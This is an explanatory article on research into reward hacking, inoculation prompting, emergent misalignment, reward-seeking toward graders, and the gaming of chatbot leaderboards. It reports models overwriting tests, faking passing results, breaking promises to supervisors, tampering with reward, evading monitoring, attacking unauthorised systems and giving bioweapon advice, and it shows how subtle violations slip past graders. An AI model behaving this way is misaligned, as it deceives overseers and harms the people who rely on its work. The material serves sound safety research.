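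In a more extreme experiment, the researchers used a dataset that contained 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all given in response to requests for the same unusual answer format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of responses when a question asked for that format. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts, known as an inoculation prompt: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this nearly eliminated the behaviour in tests without a system prompt. But when the test included the same instruction, the rate was close to 100 percent. When the test instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero to 90 percent across training runs, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could set off the behaviour.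 A different inoculation prompt suppressed it completely unless the test prompt was very similar, so these rates aren't typical of the method.

Ordinary training data can hide misalignment in the same way, without any special instruction. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 percent. Evans's account of character suggests a reason. Nothing discourages a model trained only on bad examples from becoming worse in general, but when harmless examples are included, the model can fit the data best by misbehaving only in the contexts where the bad examples appeared.

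Two changes to the training data reduced the problem in another of their experiments, in which models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned when it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 percent when it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 percent when the training responses included written reasoning and 6.3 percent when that reasoning was removed.

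### What the developer has to know in advance

An inoculation prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour, so the developer must know about it before training. OpenAI couldn't have used one against the goblins in ChatGPT until it had noticed them. The description may also need to be fairly exact. Tan and colleagues had to mention an unusual token in the prompt to protect a model against examples that showed misbehaviour only after a secret trigger. The general instruction about malice had worked on three other datasets but was much less effective on this one.

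Complicated behaviour is harder to describe in a training instruction. The hacks in the original experiments were crude, like the function that always returns 2. When the hacks were more realistic and came with plausible reasoning, short prompts asking the model to hack did little to prevent wider misalignment. A long prompt adapted from the instructions used to generate the dataset did prevent it. However, a developer who finds hacks in real training data has no such instructions to adapt.

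Wichers and colleagues report two further drawbacks. In preliminary tests, inoculation became less effective as training went on. It also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to, and one of those two became more willing to follow other kinds of harmful requests. But inoculating against a behaviour that wasn't in the data did not significantly harm performance on the task, so a wrong guess about what the data contains may do little damage.

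### Instructions compared with penalties

Both original papers tested inoculation only in fine-tuning on written examples. In RL, a developer can also lower the reward whenever a detector finds a hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at ICLR in 2026, compares inoculation with this penalty on Qwen3-4B. In one task, the model could overwrite the tests for its code. In the other, it earned part of its reward for flattering a user in a medical conversation. The best methods matched the performance of models trained where hacking was impossible, without a significant rise in hacking. But the detectors were imperfect, and results varied between training runs.

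*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clearer difference between penalties and inoculation prompts. Both brought hacking below 20 percent. The prompts worked faster, but they reduced honest success early in training, and it only partly recovered. Penalties preserved more of the model's ability to do the task properly. So did removing hacks from the examples used before RL, which also kept hacking near zero throughout.

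If a developer can reliably detect a hack, a penalty or a filter looks like a better choice than inoculation. Inoculation is more useful for hacks that a developer can describe but can't detect in individual responses.

### Reward hacking and wider misalignment in open models

The research on insecure code raises the question of whether models that discover hacks during RL also become broadly misaligned. Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack its RL tasks became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) then investigated the same question at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

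The Institute gave two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS programming problems that they could solve honestly or through any of three hacks. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt did not mention the hacks, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 artificial articles and other documents that described them.

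All four models learned to hack in the first setting, under most of the KL penalties tested. In the second, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the share of misaligned responses in runs where the model learned to hack. The average covers six tests, three of which are also shown separately. Runs from the first setting are among the most misaligned in the table.

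| Source of information about the hacks | Model | Average | Betley's questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 1.3% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
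| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Misalignment varied with the model, the setting and the random seed, which was the only difference between the two runs in each pair. Much of the measured misalignment came from a single test. In the first run of Olmo 7B with documents, misalignment averaged only 2.4 percent over the other five tests. The comparison models were trained in the same way but with no hacks available, and the Olmo 7B version still drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes it less certain that hacking caused the rise in the hacking runs.

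Even before any RL, the documents describing reward hacking significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, but did not significantly raise those of the two smaller models.

Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the training instruction on Olmo 7B, some allowing hacking and others forbidding it. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest when told to hack. Inoculation is meant to reduce misalignment, but models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest misalignment rates on the tests about monitors and colleagues. This is weak evidence against the method, because each instruction was tested in only one run and results elsewhere varied widely between seeds. Still, the success of inoculation in fine-tuning may not carry over to RL in open models.

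### Hacking without broad misalignment

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the descriptions in the prompt. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of programming tasks with loopholes and let the models find the loopholes themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It sometimes replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, so every test appeared to pass.

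The habit carried over to some new tasks, mostly ones that resembled the training or had an obvious score. But neither model became more misaligned on Betley's questions or on the six tests the Institute had used. Both models did develop emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on written examples, so they aren't immune to it.

The researchers also tried the opposite of inoculation. Partway through training, they added instructions that called reward hacking terrible and evil and told the model never to do it. If the character explanation applies to RL, a model that earns rewards by defying such an instruction should behave worse in general. Hacking dipped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores hardly changed. The models never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts that Yudelson and Ivanov read, so the models may have learned to ignore it.

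Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition to cheat. They suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character, which could explain why the Institute found more misalignment. The effect of the documents before RL fits that idea, although it appeared in only two of the four models. Yudelson and Ivanov also accept that their training may simply have been too short or poorly tuned to change the models' character.

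## The grader: what a model believes will be rewarded

A model might learn to work out what the grader will reward and then do it, using this one strategy for every task instead of a collection of separate tricks. Researchers call this reward-seeking. A belief here is information about the grader that the model has picked up and acts on. If a reward-seeking model's beliefs change, it behaves differently, even if the actual reward stays the same.

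*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model could seek reward without hacking it. It might notice that it could write the expected test answers straight into its program, predict that the grader would catch this, and solve the problem properly. The developer would get good code, but the model would have cheated if it had expected the grader to miss it.

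### The coin at the end of the level

A much simpler system shows how two goals can look the same in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, exactly as the designers wanted. But in every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

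The fault was in another part of the specification, the training levels. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in all of them, so the reward did not favour either, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

A simple success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. That is weak evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, because a program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it 55.50 percent of the time by running into it.

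More varied levels largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco's agent kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

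### Why the same remedy may not work for a grader

Moving the coin works because it creates levels where going right earns less than getting the coin. A developer can't easily create a training task where pleasing the grader earns less than doing the right thing, because the reward is whatever the grader gives.

| Situation | A model pursuing the intended goal | A model pursuing the grader's approval | Which one training favours |
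| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader rewards the intended behaviour | Behaves as intended | Behaves as intended | Neither |
| The grader rewards something else | Behaves as intended | Does what the grader rewards | The one pursuing approval |
| No grader is present | Behaves as intended | Could do almost anything | Neither, since there is no reward |

A reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly gets at least as much reward as one that pursues the intended goal. It can get less only if it misjudges the grader, and further training tends to correct such mistakes. If a developer finds a case where the grader is wrong and fixes it, the reward-seeking model changes its behaviour to match, and the two models look alike again.

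### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such models apart by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on artificial documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader favored list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed this. Both styles produce working code, so neither copy needed to choose one over the other to write correct code.

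The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a feature:

grader gap = (rate when the grader wants the feature and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent. The grader gap is then 30 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader's preference. If the rates were reversed, the gap would be −30 points, and the model would tend to follow the users' preference. A gap of zero could mean that the two preferences have equal influence or that neither has any.

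A habit that is already almost universal can't become much more common, so the researchers often measure the gap between two rates in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate. For rates of 70 and 40 percent, the gap is about 1.25. A 9-point rise is 0.36 in log-odds when it goes from 45 to 54 percent, but 2.40 when it goes from 90 to 99 percent.

The method needs two opposed preferences because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership agreed, and started writing them, so the researchers couldn't tell from the code which party it was trying to please.

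The researchers trained the copies on documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt, because a model might not believe an odd claim in a prompt or might suspect a test. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed AI models complying, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example.

### Larger gaps later in training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four came from one RL run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The researchers tested three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to cover every pair of parties in both directions.

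On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on more realistic programming exercises and on tasks with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why the results differed between tasks.

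The team also tested honesty, which matters more to most people than which kind of quotation mark a program uses. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other set swapped these two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

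| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate even before it was given any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing made little difference. Nearly all of the gap came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The late checkpoint apparently already acted as if finishing was what counted. It could also be more honest than the early checkpoint, but only when it expected the grader to reward honesty.

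In one transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and it broke the promise without telling the user. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

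### Whether the documents create the sensitivity

Training on twenty million tokens about who rewards what might teach a model to care about graders. The documents did have side effects in the honesty test. Both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because both discussed honesty so much. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's cancels any side effect that is equal in both. But if the documents make both copies more eager to please graders, that eagerness increases the gap between their rates.

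The size of a single gap is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing the gaps of two models is safer, because both models receive the same documents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. The next table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Original version | Reward-hacking version |
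| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents can't account for the rise from 33 to 86 points on their own, because both versions of GPT-OSS read the same ones. The documents also didn't mention the cheats that Redwood's models had learned. The 2-point gap in the original Kimi suggests that the documents don't make every model sensitive to graders, although a model from another company has less reason to do what OpenAI's grader rewards.

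Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of GPT-OSS, each to please a known party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Redwood's models are a more convincing check, because the researchers did not build them, whereas they revised the documents and training recipe for their own models many times to get reliable results.

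The rise across the o3 checkpoints is less certain, because a later checkpoint might remember the documents better. Suppose a model always follows the grader when it recalls what the grader wants, but recalls this in 20 percent of tasks early in training and 60 percent later. The gap would rise from 20 to 60 points even if the model's preference for the grader stayed the same. The steady gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembers the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the rise. But they didn't broadly compare the models' behavior on unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning, which could have revealed other side effects.

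*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with checkable answers, and did not find the same rise. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have worked well on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary RL comes from a single run of one family of models.

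Other evidence doesn't depend on the documents. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues describe asking a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. They also cite Anthropic's findings on its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model acts on it, but when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

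### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments (kinds of training task, each with its grader).

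A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick for getting a high score. At the start of training, the model uses the trick once for every 100 honest attempts and seeks reward once for every million. Training lasts 20 rounds, divided equally among the environments. Each round doubles the use of the trick in that round's environment and doubles reward-seeking in every environment.

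| Environments | Rounds in each | Uses of the local trick per honest attempt | Uses of reward-seeking per honest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 10,486 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.24 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.05 |

With one environment, the trick displaces everything else. With four or more, reward-seeking is more common than any of the tricks, although it began 10,000 times rarer. In this example, variety leaves each trick with too little training to stay ahead of reward-seeking, but doesn't make reward-seeking grow any faster.

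*Physics of RL* uses an earlier toy model to study the same question. In that model, however rare reward-seeking is at first, it still comes to dominate if training is varied enough. Each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed for it to dominate is multiplied by a roughly constant factor.

My numbers and the toy model both depend on how well reward-seeking carries over between environments. It carries over only if the model can work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards, which may be harder than learning a simple trick. Useful skills such as arithmetic and careful reading also carry over, so variety should favour those too. Variety was the remedy for the agent that ran past the coin, which puts developers in an awkward position. More kinds of task can stop a model from relying on a local shortcut, but they can also make it more useful for the model to learn about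 graders in general.

Researchers disagree about how common reward-seeking is. Meinke, who worked on both Apollo studies, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is more cautious. It describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because methods such as inoculation prompting may help better motives compete. The Olmo 3 result is a reason to prefer the more cautious view.

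### Violations that the grader misses

Even a grader that penalises every violation it notices can encourage violations. Suppose breaking a rule raises a response's reward by *g*, and the grader detects the violation with probability *d* and deducts *c* points when it does. Breaking the rule then changes the expected reward by *g* − *dc*, which is positive whenever *d* is below *g*/*c*. With a gain of 0.2 and a penalty of 1, breaking the rule raises the expected reward if the grader catches fewer than one in five violations.

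Some violations are harder to detect than others, so training can replace obvious ones with subtle ones. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's responses contain an obvious violation, which the grader catches 90 percent of the time, and 2 percent contain a subtle one, which it catches 5 percent of the time. With the same gain and penalty, an obvious violation loses 0.7 points on average and a subtle one gains 0.15. If training eliminates the obvious violations and raises the subtle ones to 40 percent of responses, the share that the grader flags falls from 9.1 to 2 percent. A developer who relied on that figure would conclude that the model had become much safer, even though the share of responses containing a violation had risen from 12 to 40 percent.

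A larger penalty helps discourage a violation only if the grader has some chance of detecting it. At a detection rate of 5 percent, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain. Very large penalties also cause problems, as with the models that stopped answering questions.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a task in which a model could get more done by using resources it had no permission to use. After training on task reward, the model completed more verified work both when it had permission and when it didn't, but its violations rose sharply when it didn't. In another task, the reward came from a report on a repair, and the reported score approached its maximum while the actual repair got worse. Neither problem was visible in the reward, though some of the extra work in the first task was legitimate.

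Good behaviour can also disappear when it is no longer rewarded. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites a theoretical result that when aligned behaviour puts members of a population at a disadvantage, less aligned variants replace them unless selection keeps rewarding that behaviour.

None of this requires a model to know that it has a grader. But a reward-seeking model can estimate whether anyone will notice a violation, and so it can break rules in situations where training never rewarded breaking them.

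### Anthropic's deliberately reward-hacking model

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on an experiment in which it deliberately let a model hack its rewards. It used RL to train a model the size of its Opus models on 80 environments from its own production training that it knew were hackable. The company thinks a real training run could plausibly produce a similar result if developers made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

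The model, which Anthropic calls Hacker-Opus, learned to hack the environments and then did much worse things in simulations. It attacked computer systems it had no permission to access in order to get an answer key, tampered with its own reward, and tried to evade monitoring so it could cheat. It also gave dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to please the grader or get a high score.

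The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving could not earn a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This pattern fits reward-seeking better than general malice. By contrast, models trained on insecure code showed emergent misalignment even when there was no reward to earn.

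Ordinary audits barely flagged the model for the same reason. Questions about a model's opinions, and dilemmas with no score at stake, give a reward-seeking model little reason to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaved only when a grader was visible, and then 40 percent of the time. If 5 percent of an audit's scenarios had a visible grader, the model's overall rate of misbehavior would be 2 percent. Some of Yudelson and Ivanov's reassuring results could have a similar explanation, because Betley's questions would also have missed a model that behaves badly only for a score.

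Anthropic's starting model never carried out unauthorised attacks in these simulations, so the extra training must have caused them. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of reward hacking from the effect of a large amount of additional RL. Giving a second model the same amount of training on repaired versions of the environments would separate the two. Anthropic also chose environments it knew to be flawed, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

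In its assessment of recent real incidents in which AI models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, Anthropic tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor. It could not identify a single root cause, and it admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

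## Chatbot rankings: tuning models for human votes

Developers can also study a grader and tune their models to score well with it. For many developers, the grader is the public, who vote on a website called Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A high ranking brings publicity, so companies have a reason to tune their models to voters' preferences.

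### How votes become scores

A visitor to a chatbot ranking site types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before choosing the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the names only after the vote, so voters can't favor a model for its reputation.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. If A's score is *s*_A and B's is *s*_B, the probability that A wins is

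1/(1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)).

If chatbot A leads chatbot B by 100 points, it should win 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) of the votes between them, or 64 percent. If B also leads C by 100 points, A leads C by 200 and should win 76 percent of the votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two. Developers use the same formula, with a different scale, to fit reward models to people's choices.

A small lead in score means a model is only slightly more likely to win a vote. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the ranking from June 2025, lists four models sharing third place with scores from 1417 to 1425. Under the ranking's formula, the best of the four would win only 51.2 percent of votes against the worst.

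### The version of Llama 4 that voters saw

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's head of generative AI wrote in a launch post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

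The version that people could download was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version on the ranking. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

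The released model wasn't especially weak. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on a capability index that draws on many benchmarks. The two lists contain different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable, but both are well below second place.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also changed its policy to require fair and reproducible evaluations.

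Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit." According to The Decoder, he also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The votes were probably sound, since people did prefer the experimental version's answers, but attaching that version's score to another model misled readers. Outsiders can't tell how much the tuning reduced accuracy, if at all, because they could not download the experimental version and run the usual tests on it.

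### Picking the best of many variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they acknowledge this interest. They found that companies could test unreleased models under codenames and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. In the month before Llama 4 came out, Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking. Google had 10 between January and March 2025.

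Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Against evenly matched opponents, the share of *n* votes that a model wins has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, and each percentage point is worth about 7 points of score. The score's standard error is therefore about 347/√*n*, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average exceed the true one by these amounts:

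| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

If 27 variants all have a true score of 1300, the highest score among them after 1,000 votes each will be about 1322 by chance. That 22-point gain corresponds to winning 53 percent of votes against an equally good model, and it is nearly three times the 8 points that separated the four models in joint third place.

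Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes only its best score.

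LMArena's operators have a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage of their paper and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. Both figures depend on how much they assumed the variants would differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. If the luckiest of the 27 variants keeps its first 1,000 votes and collects 9,000 more, its expected excess falls from 22 points to about 2.

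But a company's variants usually do differ in how much they appeal to voters. Suppose their true appeal has a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points reflect real appeal and 11 are luck, so in a new round of votes its lead would fall to about 35.

LMArena considers that remaining gain good, because any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". This is true only if whatever appeals to voters makes a model better, and the Llama 4 case suggests that it doesn't always. LMArena has therefore answered the objection about luck, but not the objection that private testing lets a company select for voters' tastes.

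They also denied favouring large companies. They wrote that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. By their count, they had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of deliberate favouritism. But Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, and a rule that allows everyone unlimited entries mostly helps developers with many models to enter.

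### Training on the voters' prompts

A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, so it collects more data about what voters ask when its model appears in more contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent. About 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 percent.

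LMArena objected that an 8.8 percent figure for open models left out models such as Llama, and said the correct share was 40.9 percent. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure. The main disagreement is over whether a few companies should get such a large share. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34 percent of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

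Old prompts are useful for training because voters submit some of them again. In Singh's sample, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples taken from the site. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users.

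| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Under the ranking's formula, a rise in win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent equals a gain of about 200 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, fell slightly. The training taught the model to give answers the judge preferred without making it more knowledgeable.

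LMArena replied that ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6 percent with the human ranking. But that correlation comes from existing models and may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data, just as low-cost insulin treatment stopped correlating with good health once a system was trained on cost. LMArena is right that nobody has measured the gain in human votes. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on an equal amount of conversation from elsewhere, which would have shown whether the site's own data was responsible for the gain.

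The ranking also becomes less reliable when the prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 percent. Meanwhile, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects the prompts people submitted while it was active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

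### Correcting for length and formatting

Long before Llama 4, the operators knew that voters like long, well-formatted answers. In August 2024 they introduced a correction. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains how it works. The correction adds four differences between the paired answers to the formula: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The fitting procedure then estimates both the models' scores and how much each difference sways voters.

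The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, but writes answers twice as long. If the votes as a whole show that being twice as long adds 60 points, A's corrected lead is only 10 points, and it should win about 51 percent of votes when the answers are equally long.

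Length mattered far more than the other features, and the correction changed some models' ranks substantially. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude tied for first place on hard prompts. In the June 2025 table, the correction left the top two models in place but moved an xAI model from joint third to eighth.

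After the Llama episode, Arena's operators tried adding emojis and tone to the factors the ranking adjusts for. They used a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. With these adjustments, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of 100 rating points. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

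Better models may also be more cheerful, so these figures don't prove that cheerfulness wins votes. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with length. An answer that shows its reasoning is longer and may also be more accurate, so correcting for length can penalise a model for something useful.

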